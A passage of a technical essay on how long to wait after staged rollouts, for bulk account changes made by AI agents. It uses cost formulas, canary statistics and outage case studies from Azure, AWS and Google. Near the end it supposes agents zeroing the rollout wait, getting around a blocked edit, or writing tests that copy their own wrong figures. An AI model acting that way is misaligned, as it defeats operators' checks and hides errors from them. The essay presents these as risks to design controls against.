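Google also offers a two-step cluster upgrade. In the first step, the cluster runs the new software with its features unchanged, and the customer can still safely roll back. This step can last from six hours to seven days, according to Google's *Introducing two-step control plane minor upgrades with rollback safety*. An operator could apply the same idea to account edits by ending the bake and checking the results before the recovery window closes.

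Spinnaker is a tool for managing software releases. For statistical reasons, its *Best practices for configuring canary* recommends at least 50 readings of each metric in every analysis and suggests starting with a three-hour canary, analysed once an hour. That requires a reading every 72 seconds. A monthly job would take more than four years to produce 50 readings, though one month's invoices are enough to expose a wrong billing plan.

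### Shortening the wait in an emergency

At AWS, a team can shorten the bake time for an urgent security fix, but only after very senior engineers have helped review the code, the urgency and the risk. The fix still goes through every stage in the usual order. Meanwhile, the team limits other changes in the pipeline, and engineers, who don't normally watch deployments, watch this one.

Microsoft advises companies to decide in advance who can approve a faster rollout and under what conditions. If an emergency limits testing before release, the team should still run the tests as soon as it can, separately from the rollout. For an extremely critical vulnerability, Microsoft can send a change to all of Azure at once. It may also speed up a repair when the harm customers are already suffering justifies the risk of a new fault. Microsoft describes such exceptions as very rare.

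These exceptions are reasonable when waiting would clearly do more harm. But an urgent repair can have delayed effects too. In 2021, Slack removed its DNS signatures in response to an outage, which made the outage much worse. Moving 10,000 accounts to a revised contract would rarely be urgent enough to justify the risk.

An operator using AI agents could follow Amazon's example and let only a senior person shorten a bake. An agent with permission to change the rollout settings might set the wait to zero if told to finish quickly, and both ECS and Google Kubernetes Engine accept that value.

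### Rules for changes made by AI agents

As of early December 2026, no company appears to have published a bake time specifically for changes made by AI agents. The closest case is Amazon's response to outages in its retail business. Fortune (2026) cites a press report that Amazon had told staff about a "trend of incidents" in recent months, related to "Gen-AI assisted changes" among other factors.

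Amazon brought back some human and procedural checks for 90 days, according to The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*. Amazon denied that junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior colleague's approval for every AI-assisted change, and said the incidents did not involve AWS. The reported measures concern review before a change is released, and the article gives no waiting time after release.

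Until such rules exist, operators can start with the bake time they already use for the same kind of change, since an invoice goes out on the same date whether a person or an agent edited the account. They also need to make sure that the wait applies to the agent. Amazon and Meta build their waits into their deployment systems, but an agent that edits accounts directly through an administration tool may not go through any such system. Nothing would then make it stop after the first 100 accounts.

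### Published waits compared with common schedules

The table shows the chance that a scheduled event falls within each wait if the operator makes the change at a random point in the cycle. It assumes a 30-day billing month. The certificate column refers to the first failed renewal of a 90-day certificate due for renewal on day 60. The one-year term starts on the day of the change. For Azure Front Door, the wait is the length of the whole rollout, so the last two groups may be only minutes or days apart.

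| Rule and wait | What it was designed to catch | Daily job | Weekly job | Monthly billing | 90-day certificate | One-year term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon ECS default, 10 minutes | Errors and slow responses in live traffic | Under 1% | Under 1% | Under 1% | Under 1% | 0% |
| Azure Front Door customer settings, about 45 minutes | Settings that crash the servers | 3% | Under 1% | Under 1% | Under 1% | 0% |
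| Spinnaker's starting point, 3 hours | Measurable differences from the old version | 13% | 2% | Under 1% | Under 1% | 0% |
| AWS after the first regional wave, 12 hours | Slow-burning harm, especially when traffic is light | 50% | 7% | 2% | 1% | 0% |
| Azure API Management, at least 24 hours | Problems in the first regions to get an update | 100% | 14% | 3% | 2% | 0% |
| Google Kubernetes Engine default, 7 days | Customers' software failing on a new version | 100% | 100% | 23% | 12% | 0% |
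| Azure Front Door software, 2–3 weeks | Software faults that could spread worldwide | 100% | 100% | 47–70% | 23–35% | 0% |
| Google Kubernetes Engine maximum, 30 days | The same, when the customer needs more time to test | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% | 0% |

These are the chances that the event happens, and somebody still has to check the result, which for certificates means reading the renewal logs.

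All the waits of a week or more are for software upgrades, while the row for customer settings is one of the two fastest. With a one-week wait, an operator can raise the 23% for monthly billing to 100% by changing the canary accounts in the week before the invoices go out, but no choice of date helps with the one-year term.

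## Calculating how long to wait

A bake can catch an error in a scheduled job only if the job runs before the bake ends. Suppose the job runs every *P* days, and the operator starts a bake of *W* days without regard to the schedule, so that every point in the cycle is equally likely. Then

**chance that the job runs during the bake = *W* / *P***, up to a maximum of 1.

A seven-day bake therefore has a 23% chance (7/30) of including a monthly billing run. An operator can estimate how long a bake is worthwhile by adding up such chances for different kinds of fault and putting a price on both the wait and the harm.

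### Time to notice the error

Somebody also has to notice the error before the bake ends. If the detection delay is *d* days, the job has to run at least *d* days before the end, which lowers the chance of catching the error to (*W* − *d*) / *P*. To be certain to catch it, the bake has to last *P* + *d* days. For a monthly job whose errors take three days to notice, that is 33 days, longer than the 30-day maximum in Google Kubernetes Engine.

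Automatic monitoring also takes time to detect errors. Li and colleagues report that Gandalf, Microsoft's rollout monitor, could decide in about five minutes with its quick analysis and in about three hours with its thorough one. With a three-hour delay, a 24-hour bake has an 87.5% chance (21/24) of catching an error in a daily job. Extending the bake to 27 hours raises this to 100%.

Assuming a random start makes sense for a company that is choosing one bake time for many changes. For a single change, the operator can look up when the scheduled jobs run. In the example of the 10,000 accounts, the agent changed the canary on Tuesday the 3rd and the deletion job ran on Sunday, so a one-day bake had no chance of including it, even though the formula gives a one-in-seven chance for a weekly job.

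Elapsed-time faults need no such average, because the change itself starts the timer. If the harm comes *T* days after the change, a bake catches it when *W* is at least *T* + *d* and misses it otherwise.

### Combining different kinds of fault

Operators rarely know in advance whether a change contains a fault, or which kind. Let *F*(*W*) be the share of all faults that show up during a bake of *W* days. The operator calculates it by multiplying each kind's share of all faults by the chance that a fault of that kind shows up in that time, then adding the results.

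In this invented example, 40% of a company's faulty bulk changes do harm at once, 25% when a daily job runs, 15% when a weekly job runs, 15% at some point in a 30-day billing cycle, and 5% at some point over 90 days. Somebody notices each fault as soon as it does harm, which keeps the arithmetic simple.

| When the harm comes | Share of all faults | Seen within 1 day | Seen within 7 days | Seen within 30 days |
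|---|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Daily job | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Weekly job | 15% | 2.1% | 15% | 15% |
| 30-day cycle | 15% | 0.5% | 3.5% | 15% |
| Over 90 days | 5% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| **Total, *F*(*W*)** | **100%** | **67.7%** | **83.9%** | **96.7%** |

Two thirds of the faults appear on the first day, another 16% over the next six days, and 13% over the 23 days after that.

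A change can still be faulty after a clean bake, meaning a waiting period in which no fault appears. If *p* is the chance of a fault before the bake and *F* is the chance that a faulty change shows its fault during the bake, the chance afterwards is *p*(1 − *F*) / (1 − *pF*). If *p* is 5%, the chance falls to 1.7% after one clean day, 0.8% after seven and 0.2% after 30. At that starting rate, about one in 60 of an agent's bulk changes that pass a one-day bake is still faulty.

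### The cheapest wait

Let *c* be what the company loses for each day it holds the change back, and *L* the loss if a fault escapes the bake. Then

**expected cost = *cW* + *pL*(1 − *F*(*W*))**

The first term is the loss from waiting. The second is the chance of a fault, times the loss it would cause, times the chance that the bake misses it. The formula counts the whole wait even if a fault ends the bake early, but that makes little difference when only one change in twenty is faulty.

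Suppose *p* is 5% and *L* is $500,000, so *pL* is $25,000. The daily cost of waiting depends on the purpose of the change. If a revised contract would earn three cents more per day from each of 9,900 accounts, waiting costs about $300 a day.

| Wait | Expected loss from missed faults | Total if a day costs $100 | Total if a day costs $300 | Total if a day costs $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $15,000 | $15,000 | $15,000 | $15,000 |
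| 1 day | $8,075 | $8,175 | $8,375 | **$9,075** |
| 7 days | $4,028 | $4,728 | **$6,128** | $11,028 |
| 30 days | $833 | **$3,833** | $9,833 | $30,833 |
| 90 days | $0 | $9,000 | $27,000 | $90,000 |

The best wait is seven days at $300 a day, 30 days at $100 and one day at $1,000. To find where the answer changes, compare what each extra stretch of waiting saves. Going from seven days to 30 cuts the expected loss by $3,194, or about $139 for each of the 23 days, so the longer wait is worthwhile only if a day costs less than that. The same sum for the other stretches gives:

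| Cost of waiting one day | Best wait |
|---|---|
| Less than about $14 | 90 days |
| $14 to $139 | 30 days |
| $139 to $675 | 7 days |
| $675 to $6,925 | 1 day |
| More than $6,925 | None |

These ranges are wide, so rough estimates are often good enough. An operator who is unsure of *p* can also work out which values of *p* would make a given wait the best one. With a loss of $500,000 and a daily cost of $300, seven days is the best wait for any *p* between about 2.2% and 10.8%. This helps companies that have only just started using AI agents, because they have few past changes from which to estimate how often such changes go wrong.

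The best wait is longer when people take time to notice faults. If they take two days to notice each one, the waits of 1, 7 and 30 days become 3, 9 and 32 days.

### Why the best wait falls at the end of a cycle

In this example, the best wait is never four or twelve days. Each extra day between day one and day seven adds the same amount to *F*(*W*), so if the second day is worth its cost, so is every later day up to the seventh. By day seven, the bake is certain to have included a weekly job, and the value of one more day drops from $675 to $139.

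When a fault depends on elapsed time, ending the wait just before it would appear is even worse. Suppose the 15% of faults that depended on a weekly job came instead from tokens that expire after seven days, and each day of waiting costs $300. The expected cost is then $8,911 for a one-day wait, $9,717 for six days and $6,128 for seven. Operators who stop after six days have paid for most of the wait and still miss the token fault.

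*The Defect Is in the Arithmetic Between the Files* (2026) measured a curve with similar steps in a test of payment software. The tester stopped a payment job at the worst possible moment, left it down for a random time, and checked whether a customer was charged twice. Some defects cause a double charge only after a long enough outage. The tester found 15% of these defects when the longest simulated outage was five minutes and 59% when it was 30 minutes, but no more when it was two hours. The tester found 71% with a maximum of four hours and all of them with a maximum of 12 hours.

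The steps are in outage length rather than bake time, but the practical problem is the same. An engineer who saw no new defects between 30 minutes and two hours could easily have concluded that none were left. Running more five-minute trials did not help either, because they could not reveal defects that appear only in a 12-hour outage.

Operators can also shorten the wait by choosing when to start. In the example of the 10,000 accounts, a deletion job runs on Sunday the 29th and invoices go out on Tuesday the 1st, so a four-day bake from Saturday the 28th to Wednesday the 2nd includes both. With the invented mix of faults, that bake would reveal about 95% of them, compared with 76% for a four-day bake that starts at a random time.

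But if the change is ready on the 3rd, each day of holding it until the 28th delays the wider rollout as much as a day of baking would. The operators might as well change the canary on the 3rd and promote on the 2nd of the next month, since the promotion date is the same and they would also see the seven-day tokens fail.

### Why a larger canary does not bring a date nearer

*W*/*P* does not depend on the number of accounts in the canary, so 5,000 accounts have to wait for their invoices as long as 100 do.

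A larger canary also makes the bake more expensive, because every fault the bake catches affects the canary accounts. Suppose the $500,000 loss is spread evenly over 10,000 accounts. With 100 accounts in the canary, the faults that a 30-day bake catches cost $242 on average. With 5,000 accounts, they cost $12,083, several times the expected loss that remains after a seven-day bake.

*Automating Staged Rollout with Reinforcement Learning* (Pritchard, Nagaraju and Fiondella, 2022) assumes that faults are discovered faster in proportion to the number of users. In its model, moving from 50 internal testers to 1,000 users makes time pass 20 times as fast, and moving to 10,000 makes it pass 200 times as fast. By that rule, 1,000 users would complete a 30-day billing cycle in a day and a half, although the cycle takes 30 days however many users there are. The researchers call the rule a simplification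 that needs data from real rollouts. They tried the model on a record of 136 software defects found in about 25 hours of testing, which gives little indication of how well it would work for month-end faults.

The rule does work for some trigger-dependent faults. If one customer in 200 switches plans each month, as before, a canary of 500 accounts instead of 100 raises the chance of seeing a switch in the first month from 39% to 92%. Watching 500 accounts for one month gives the same chance as watching 100 for five months. A larger canary also helps when the items have timers already running that started at different times, as certificates do.

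### The warning after promotion

A bake that is too short to catch an elapsed-time fault can still give the operators time to limit the damage. Suppose they change the canary on day 0 and everything else on day *D*, and the harm comes *T* days after each change. The canary fails on day *T*, and the other items fail on day *T* + *D*. The operators notice the first failure *d* days after it happens, which leaves them

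**time to act = *D* − *d***

before the others start to fail. The result does not depend on *T*. A one-day bake gives at most one day's warning whether the fault takes a week or a year to appear, provided that someone is still watching the canary.

With the seven-day tokens, the canary accounts lost their connections at 10 a.m. on Tuesday the 10th. If the operators understood the problem by 4 p.m., they had 18 hours before the other 9,900 accounts failed. An agent could issue new tokens in minutes, so the operators would spend most of that time finding the cause and agreeing on the correction.

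If the correction took two days, the warning would not leave enough time to make it. A bake should therefore last at least as long as the detection delay plus the repair time, even if the fault itself would appear only after the bake ends.

Making the change gradually gives more warning. Suppose the agent had changed 1,100 accounts each morning from Wednesday the 4th, and the operators stopped it on the afternoon of Tuesday the 10th. By then it would have changed 7,700 of the 9,900 accounts. If the operators needed until Thursday afternoon to correct the tokens, only the 2,200 accounts changed on the 4th and 5th would lose their connections, instead of all 9,900.

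Calendar faults give no such warning, so one that escapes the bake causes the full loss, *L*. If the operators correct an elapsed-time fault during the warning, it harms only the canary, and the loss is far smaller. When two faults are equally likely and equally harmful, it therefore makes sense to prioritize the one with a fixed date.

### Estimating delays from past incidents

The hardest figures to obtain are the shares of faults that appear at once, after a day, after a week and so on. A company can estimate these shares from its own history, but if it only lists past incidents and measures the delay in each, the delays will look too short.

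Epidemiologists have the same difficulty when they estimate an incubation period, the time from infection to first symptoms. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (Charniga, Park and colleagues, 2024) explains that doctors usually learn of an infection only when symptoms develop. People infected last week who will fall ill next month are missing from the data, so short incubation periods are overrepresented. Statisticians call this right truncation. A list of incidents has the same gap, because a faulty change is added only after it has done harm.

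Charniga and colleagues recommend working forwards from the first event, which here means listing the changes and following each one. Some changes will be too recent for a slow fault to have appeared, so the company knows only that they have done no harm so far. This is called right censoring. Leaving these changes out of the analysis also makes the delays look shorter than they are.

The Kaplan–Meier method, which the researchers suggest for such data, uses each change for as long as the company has watched it. Take an invented record of 400 bulk changes, half of them made 90 days ago and half 30 days ago:

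- Within 30 days of being made, 16 of the 400 changes did harm, eight from each half.
- Between day 30 and day 90, four more of the older changes did harm, out of the 192 that had done none so far.

In a simple list, 16 of the 20 incidents, or 80%, came within 30 days. The Kaplan–Meier method multiplies the shares of changes that caused no harm in each period, here 384/400 for the first 30 days and 188/192 for the next 60, which gives 94%. So 4% of changes do harm within 30 days and 6% within 90, and only two thirds of the faults seen within 90 days appear in the first 30. A company that used the 80% figure would overestimate how much its 30-day bake catches.

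Even the corrected figure covers only the first 90 days. No method can find delays longer than the period the data covers. EE's change to its call records, for example, took almost six years to cost anyone money.

Rapid growth in the number of changes also biases the observed delays towards short ones, as rapid growth in cases does in an epidemic. Suppose a company doubles its number of bulk changes every 30 days, as it might after adopting agents, and that faults appearing immediately and faults appearing after 90 days are equally common among those changes. Today's late faults come from changes made 90 days ago, when the company was making an eighth as many. Eight of every nine faults that appear today will therefore be immediate ones.

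The dates are often uncertain. If staff check deletions once a week, harm they find on Monday may have begun on any of the previous seven days. Charniga and colleagues advise treating such a date as a range. Using the day of discovery instead would count the detection delay as part of the onset delay.

A wrong diagnosis can also remove a long delay from the record. Gandalf attributed a problem to a customer's recent update when an earlier update had caused it by deleting a folder, so the data included a false short delay instead of the real, longer one.

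Canary tests also watch devices for different lengths of time. *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry* analyses a real test in which devices joined at random as their users opened an app, and half got the new version. A memory leak that takes six hours to cause a crash cannot yet have done so on a device that joined an hour ago. The method therefore estimates how many devices would have run out of memory by a given time if all had received the new version.

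Good records make all these estimates easier. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* recommends recording each canary's start and end times, how much use it had, its measurements and alerts, and the reason for any rollback. For slow faults, the company also has to link incidents to the change long after the canary has ended.

With such records, a team can test its bake times instead of relying on inherited ones. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026), a paper on replacing machine-learning models as their data changes, treats the size of the canary window as an experimental variable rather than "fixed operational folklore".

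Most companies will still have too few incidents to measure the slowest faults. If 5% of bulk changes are faulty, 200 changes will produce ten faults on average. A kind of fault that makes up 5% of all faults would then appear an average of 0.5 times, so its absence from the record is weak evidence that it doesn't occur. It is safer to start from a list of the jobs and expiry dates that could reveal an error, and use past incidents to adjust the share of faults assigned to each.

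### Older models of when to release

The cost formula has a close ancestor in software testing. Around 1980, Goel and Okumoto asked when a company should stop testing a program and release it. Awasthi and Chaudhary (2009), in *Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing*, restate their answer. Testing costs a fixed amount per day, and a fault costs more to repair after release than before. The expected number of faults found by day *t* is *a*(1 − e^(−*bt*)), where *a* is the total and *b* is the rate at which testers find each one. In the notation used here, with *p* for *a*, the best wait is

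***W* = (1/*b*) ln(*bpL*/*c*)**

If waiting is so expensive that *c* is at least *bpL*, the best choice is not to test at all. The invented example has a similar cut-off, at $6,925 a day.

Goel and Okumoto's curve differs mainly in its shape. It rises smoothly and flattens out, which suits faults that users find by chance. Suppose a team sees 67.7% of faults appear on the first day and fits this curve to them, which makes *b* about 1.13. With a waiting cost of $100 a day, the formula gives a wait of five days and predicts that 99.6% of faults will have appeared by then. In the invented example, only 78% have appeared by day five, and the best wait is 30 days.

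Manufacturers must decide how long to run new parts before selling them so that the weak ones fail in the factory, a practice called burn-in. *Burn-In* (Block and Savits, 1997) surveys the mathematics, including cost functions for choosing the length. A common model has a "bathtub" failure rate, which is high at first, then low, then rises again as parts wear out. Early on, each hour that a part survives therefore makes it less likely to fail in the next hour. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a change to a billing plan, because 27 days without problems are no evidence about the invoices due on day 28.

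Zhao, Liu and Deb (2019), in *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework*, compare three methods they developed at Uber for releasing features to users gradually. The first follows a fixed timetable, such as 1%, 5%, 20%, 50% and 100% of users on successive days. The second chooses the number of users needed to detect a given amount of harm. The third releases as quickly as it can while keeping the estimated risk below a limit, for example that no more than 1,000 users stop taking trips.

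The researchers tested the methods by artificially worsening a measurement by about 5% for users with the new feature. All three detected the harm in at least 97% of trials, after 44 to 63 hours on average. But the harm was present from the start, so detecting it only required collecting enough data.

A feature with a delayed fault would look harmless at first, and the risk-based method releases harmless-looking features fastest. On average, it took 47 hours to release features to all users in simulated data and 52 hours in real data, compared with 61 and 67 hours for the slower timetable. A monthly job has about a 7% chance of running within 52 hours. Zhao and colleagues warn that the absence of an alert does not prove a feature is sound, but the reason they give is that the sample may be too small.

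*Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) goes further by setting a budget for the harm that a whole release may do. Before each stage, its method calculates how many users can get the new version while keeping the chance of exceeding the budget below a chosen level. The paper also notes that the drawbacks of going slowly add up at companies that release thousands of features a year. But the method doesn't count harm that has not yet started against the budget, so the next stage can be larger than it should be.

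Pritchard and colleagues had a program learn by trial and error when to move to the next stage, balancing downtime against delivery time. On average it did worse than the best fixed waits, with about 2.8 times the downtime or 2.7 times the delivery time. The comparison favored the fixed waits, because the researchers chose them using the full data.

The 2019 and 2022 papers still serve as background for work on AI systems, including *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026), which covers updates to robots and other systems built from AI components. Operators of AI agents could use such methods to decide how many accounts to change at each stage, and add a minimum wait based on when the jobs that read the changed settings are scheduled to run.

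## Making delayed effects appear sooner

Waiting for an invoice run or an expiry date costs the company money every day. Operators can often shorten the wait by triggering the event early for the canary accounts or a test account. For example, they can run the invoice job or renew the certificate today, or set a test system's clock to next month. An error that depends on the event then appears within hours instead of weeks.

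### Caches

If a record has a TTL of 24 hours, the operators can prepare for a change to it in three steps:

1. At least 24 hours before the change, they lower the TTL to five minutes. By the time of the change, every copy with the old TTL has expired.
2. They make the change, and caches that respect the TTL fetch the new record within five minutes.
3. Once they have checked the results, they restore the longer TTL.

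The 24-hour wait now comes before the change, when nothing is at risk, and can overlap with other preparation. A correction would also spread within five minutes. Microsoft recommends DNS TTLs of five to ten minutes for websites that may have to switch to a backup route. Shorter TTLs increase traffic, because a five-minute copy needs up to 288 times as many refreshes as a 24-hour one. Delays add up when one cache sits behind another. In Microsoft's example, a ten-minute cache and an application that checks for new settings every minute can together delay a change by 11 minutes.

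The operators can also clear the canary's caches right after the change. Every request then reads the new record, so an error appears at its full rate immediately. But the operators cannot clear caches that belong to other companies, such as the resolvers in Slack's outage.

Clearing too many caches at once can itself cause an outage. Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) describes a deployment on 29 September 2026 that cleared a service's caches at the busiest time of day. Two other defects made most lookups bypass the cache, and traffic to the system behind it rose to about 20 times the normal level. Customers of Azure's AI services in Sweden had errors and delays for almost six hours. Clearing only the canary's caches, at a quiet hour, is safer.

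### Certificates and tokens

To test renewal, the operators force it on a few canary certificates, then check that the servers have loaded the new ones. This exposes a broken renewal process the same day, unless the issuer reuses an earlier domain check.

Forcing a token refresh would catch only some errors. If the agent had removed the permission that customers' software needs to renew its tokens, the refresh would fail at once. In the main example, though, the agent set the token lifetime to seven days instead of ninety, so a forced refresh would succeed and produce another seven-day token. Somebody would have to compare the new token's expiry date with the contract to find that error.

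### Scheduled jobs and deletions

Operators can find the nightly jobs that read the changed setting and run them early on the canary accounts and a similar number of control accounts. They send the output somewhere no other system reads, then compare the two groups. They can test a monthly billing run the same way if the billing system can draft invoices without sending them. The drafts can't include usage that hasn't happened yet, but they are enough to show that an account is on the wrong billing plan.

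A job that deletes data or takes payments should not run for real as a test. J.P. Morgan Securities lost its emails that way. For a retention rule, operators can instead list what the job would delete. They should produce the list with the job's own selection code, because a separate query might not reproduce a mistake in that code. For example, a query for the folder "container1" would not list "container11", even if the deletion rule covered both.

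Web firewalls have a similar preview. Microsoft's *Use Front Door WAF policy in prevention mode* describes a detection mode, in which the firewall logs every request that matches a rule but takes no action against it. The operator looks for legitimate requests in the log and adjusts the rules before letting the firewall block traffic. This might take several weeks, according to Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions for Azure Web Application Firewall on Azure Front Door*. The preview prevents harm, but it doesn't save much time because the operator still has to wait for real requests. A retention preview is much quicker because the records already exist.

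### Simulated clocks

Some billing systems let a tester move time forward. Stripe has "test clocks", which control the date for chosen customers in a sandbox, a test environment separate from real accounts. Stripe's *API and advanced usage* explains how to use them. For the billing plan in the example, the operators would:

1. Create a clock set to the 1st of the month and a test customer with 40 users on the flat fee.
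2. Advance the clock to the 3rd and make the same edit as the agent.
3. Advance it to the 1st of the next month, which takes a few seconds, and read the draft invoice.
4. Advance it by another hour, so that the invoice becomes final and the system takes payment.

A test should edit an existing subscription, as the agent did, instead of starting a new one on the new plan, because the edit can change the next invoice. In Stripe's example, a customer moves from a $50 plan to a $100 plan halfway through January. The next invoice is for $125, which is the usual $100 plus $50 for half a month on the new plan, minus $25 for the unused half month on the old one. A customer who had started on the new plan would be billed $100.

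A test clock can bring distant events forward too. Stripe's *Test your Billing integration* gives the example of a failed payment at an annual renewal, and Stripe's *Test clocks* mentions expiring discounts and overdue subscriptions. Without a clock, a tester can set a free trial to end in a few minutes. But the trial may then end before the system has processed the notice that normally goes out three days earlier, which can hide an error in the notice.

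### Supplying the missing event

If a fault appears only after a particular event, the operators have to cause that event themselves. They might move a test account to another plan, close it, or give new code the unusual input it was written to handle. A policy with blank fields triggered Google's June 2025 outage, and one such policy in a test region would have crashed the faulty code there.

This works only for events that somebody thinks of. Fuzz testing covers more cases by automatically generating many odd or invalid inputs, but a fault that appears only after several specific changes in a specific order can still go undetected.

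### One afternoon instead of a month

With these methods, the company with 10,000 accounts could have found all three errors on Tuesday the 3rd:

| Setting | Test | Result | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing plan | Draft an invoice for a customer with 40 users | $800 | $500 |
| Token lifetime | Set a test system's clock eight days ahead | Software cannot connect | Software connects |
| Data retention | List what the deletion job would remove if it ran now | 337 days of data per account | 2 days of data per account |

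The last column has to come from the contract.

### What a forced run misses

A forced run on 100 accounts in the afternoon differs from the real run in several ways, most obviously in volume. Stripe allows three customers in each simulation, so testing 100 accounts would take 34 simulations. Even those would not show whether the billing system can handle 10,000 invoices on the 1st. Mizuho's cash machines failed because a bulk change at month end filled a file to capacity, which a small trial would not have done.

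Simulations also leave out outside parties. Stripe does not collect bank debit payments while a test clock advances. It tries to collect them afterwards, so a subscription whose payment will fail is still marked "active" when the clock stops, and a tester who checks only then would think the payment had worked. No simulation can show how a customer's accounts department will react to a new invoice format.

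Microsoft also describes an outage on 30 September 2026 that began when a temporary pause on updates expired. Many network gateways then updated and restarted within a short time, and each had to fetch its configuration. An earlier change had slowed these fetches, and the regional systems that served them could not keep up. Customers in more than 30 regions had problems. A test that restarted one gateway would probably have shown at most a slightly slower start.

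A forced run is therefore best at finding wrong values and broken steps. Operators still need to watch the first real run for faults that depend on load or on other companies, preferably while the change is limited to the canary.

### The Azure Front Door outage of 29 October 2025

A test lasting a few seconds could probably have prevented an outage of more than eight hours at Azure Front Door, Microsoft's network of servers for delivering web pages.

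When a customer changes a setting, Front Door's servers load the new configuration, begin using it, and later free the memory that held the old one. Tiwari and colleagues trace the outage to a bug in this cleanup, in the code that tracked whether anything was still using the old memory. A particular series of valid customer changes, processed by two versions of Microsoft's software, produced a configuration that exposed the bug.

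Pingoru's *Global issue with Azure FrontDoor CDN* (2025) reproduces Microsoft's review, which gives the times in UTC:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 15:35 | A customer's change creates the bad configuration |
| 15:36 | Servers in a pre-production stage load it, and health checks pass |
| 15:39 | Most sites have the configuration |
| 15:41 | The pre-production servers start to crash |
| 15:43 | The protection system stops all further configuration changes |
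| 15:45 | Servers are crashing at sites worldwide |
| 17:40 | Engineers begin sending out a repaired configuration |
| 00:05 | Service is back to normal |

The rollout waited only about a minute at each of its several stages, but servers crashed about five minutes after loading the configuration. This was an elapsed-time fault with a very short delay. The pre-production servers, which served as canaries, failed first as intended, but by then most of the other sites had the same configuration, and stopping the rollout at 15:43 could not remove it from them.

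The delay also kept the automatic rollback from working. After each successful rollout, the system saved the configuration as "last known good", to be restored automatically if a later change failed. The bad configuration had passed every health check, so the system saved it as the good copy. Engineers chose to remove the bad settings by hand rather than go back to an older copy. The servers then had to reload hundreds of thousands of customer configurations, which took about four and a half hours.

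An operator of AI agents could make the same mistake by backing up all account settings after a clean 24-hour bake and overwriting the previous backup. The operator should keep the backup from before the change until the delayed jobs have run. Stored copies helped in the September 2026 outage, when gateways that could not fetch their configuration for about 30 minutes automatically went back to a stored copy and reconnected.

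### Microsoft's repairs

After the outage, Microsoft blocked customers' configuration changes until 5 November while it added safeguards. It fixed the bugs, added stages to the rollout and lengthened the waits between them, which slowed the whole rollout to about 45 minutes.

A much smaller increase would have caught this fault. A six-minute wait at the pre-production stage would have added about five minutes to the rollout and stopped it there. But Microsoft learned only from the outage that the fault took five minutes to appear, and another might take ten.

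Microsoft therefore also removed the delay. Servers now process each configuration synchronously, finishing all the work before they report that they are healthy. Tiwari and colleagues say that an incompatible configuration now becomes apparent within 10 seconds at every stage. In the September 2026 outage, gateways without such a rule reported that they were healthy before they had their configuration back, so the system went on to update their backups, and some customers lost both a gateway and its backup.

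Microsoft then added a process it calls the Food Taster to every server. It loads each new configuration before the rest of the server does. It handles no customer traffic, so customers aren't affected if it crashes. According to Tiwari and colleagues, engineers sent it a faulty configuration in a drill in January 2026. The Food Taster crashed as intended, and the system halted the update in about five seconds. The process presumably cannot reveal a fault that appears only when customers use the new configuration.

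### Buying speed back

With these tests in place, Microsoft began to shorten the rollout again:

| Date | Time for a customer's change to reach all sites |
|---|---|
| Before the outage | 5–10 minutes |
| After the outage | About 45 minutes |
| March 2026 | About 20 minutes |
| Latest published figure | Up to 15 minutes |

The latest figure comes from the undated edition of Microsoft's *Azure Front Door frequently asked questions (FAQ)* for Azure in China. A second change made while the first is still spreading is queued behind it, so two in a row can take about 30 minutes. Microsoft says it is working on further reductions. It first hoped to reach 15 minutes in January 2026, but in March it moved the target to the end of April.

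Microsoft has removed about 30 of the 35 to 40 minutes it added, but the work took months and some customers were annoyed. Mustafaev (2026) complained in *Any timeline when AFD cache purges be back to normal?* that clearing a cache took 20 minutes, compared with at most a minute on Amazon's rival service.

Microsoft set a good example by lengthening the wait first, which it could do quickly, and shortening it only after building tests and trying them on a deliberate fault. The hypothetical company could likewise put a wrong plan on a test account and see whether its invoice check finds the error. Until the check has passed such a trial, the company has little reason to shorten its bake.

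The invented mix of faults from the cost calculation gives a rough estimate of the possible saving. If forced runs on the first day catch 80% of the faults that would otherwise wait for a weekly job or a 30-day cycle, the share of all faults that appear within one day rises from 68% to about 90%. With waiting costs of $300 a day, the best of the waits compared in that example falls from seven days to one, and the expected cost falls from $6,128 to about $2,900. These figures leave out the cost of building the tests, which is easier to justify for a company that makes bulk changes every week than for one that makes them once a year.

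### Tests that an agent can prepare

An AI agent could do much of the preparation. With read-only access to the company's code and schedules, it could find the jobs that read each setting and list the dates they run. It could also create sandbox customers, write the script that advances their clock, draft invoices for comparison and list the records that a retention rule would delete. There is already some demand for this help. Tessl's *stripe-subscription-billing-test-author* is a published set of instructions, apparently for coding agents, on writing subscription tests with Stripe's clocks. It doesn't show how well agents write these tests.

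Someone other than the agent has to set the expected amounts, taking them from the signed contracts without seeing the agent's figures first. An agent that misread the contract when it made the edit would probably also use $800 as the expected invoice amount in its test, and the test would pass.

The agent's list of delayed effects needs a separate check. If the agent doesn't know, for example, that a quarterly job reads the billing plan, it will leave that job out of both its edit and its tests. A reviewer could build a second list from other records, such as the job scheduler, the database's log of which programs read the plan, and the finance department's calendar.

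Two independent lists also give a rough estimate of how many effects are on neither. Suppose the agent lists 12 delayed effects and the reviewer lists 10, with eight on both lists. The agent found eight of the reviewer's ten, or 80%. If it found 80% of all the effects, there are 12 / 0.8 = 15 in total. The two lists together contain 14, so about one is still missing. Biologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate animal populations. It fails if the reviewer starts from the agent's list and approves it, because all 12 effects then appear on both lists and the estimate of missing effects is zero. Even with separate lists, the estimate is likely to be low, because an obscure job is hard for both the agent and the reviewer to find.

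The agent must also have no way to skip the tests. Front Door had a smaller outage on 9 October 2025. Its protection system had correctly blocked a bad configuration, but engineers cleaning up the blocked data by hand bypassed the system, and the configuration spread to sites in Europe and Africa. An agent told to finish a bulk change could similarly try to get around a blocked edit. Microsoft now puts cleanup work through the same stages and health checks as any other change. A company could apply that rule to its agents by giving them no way to edit the accounts outside those stages and checks.

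## What the wait costs when agents are fast

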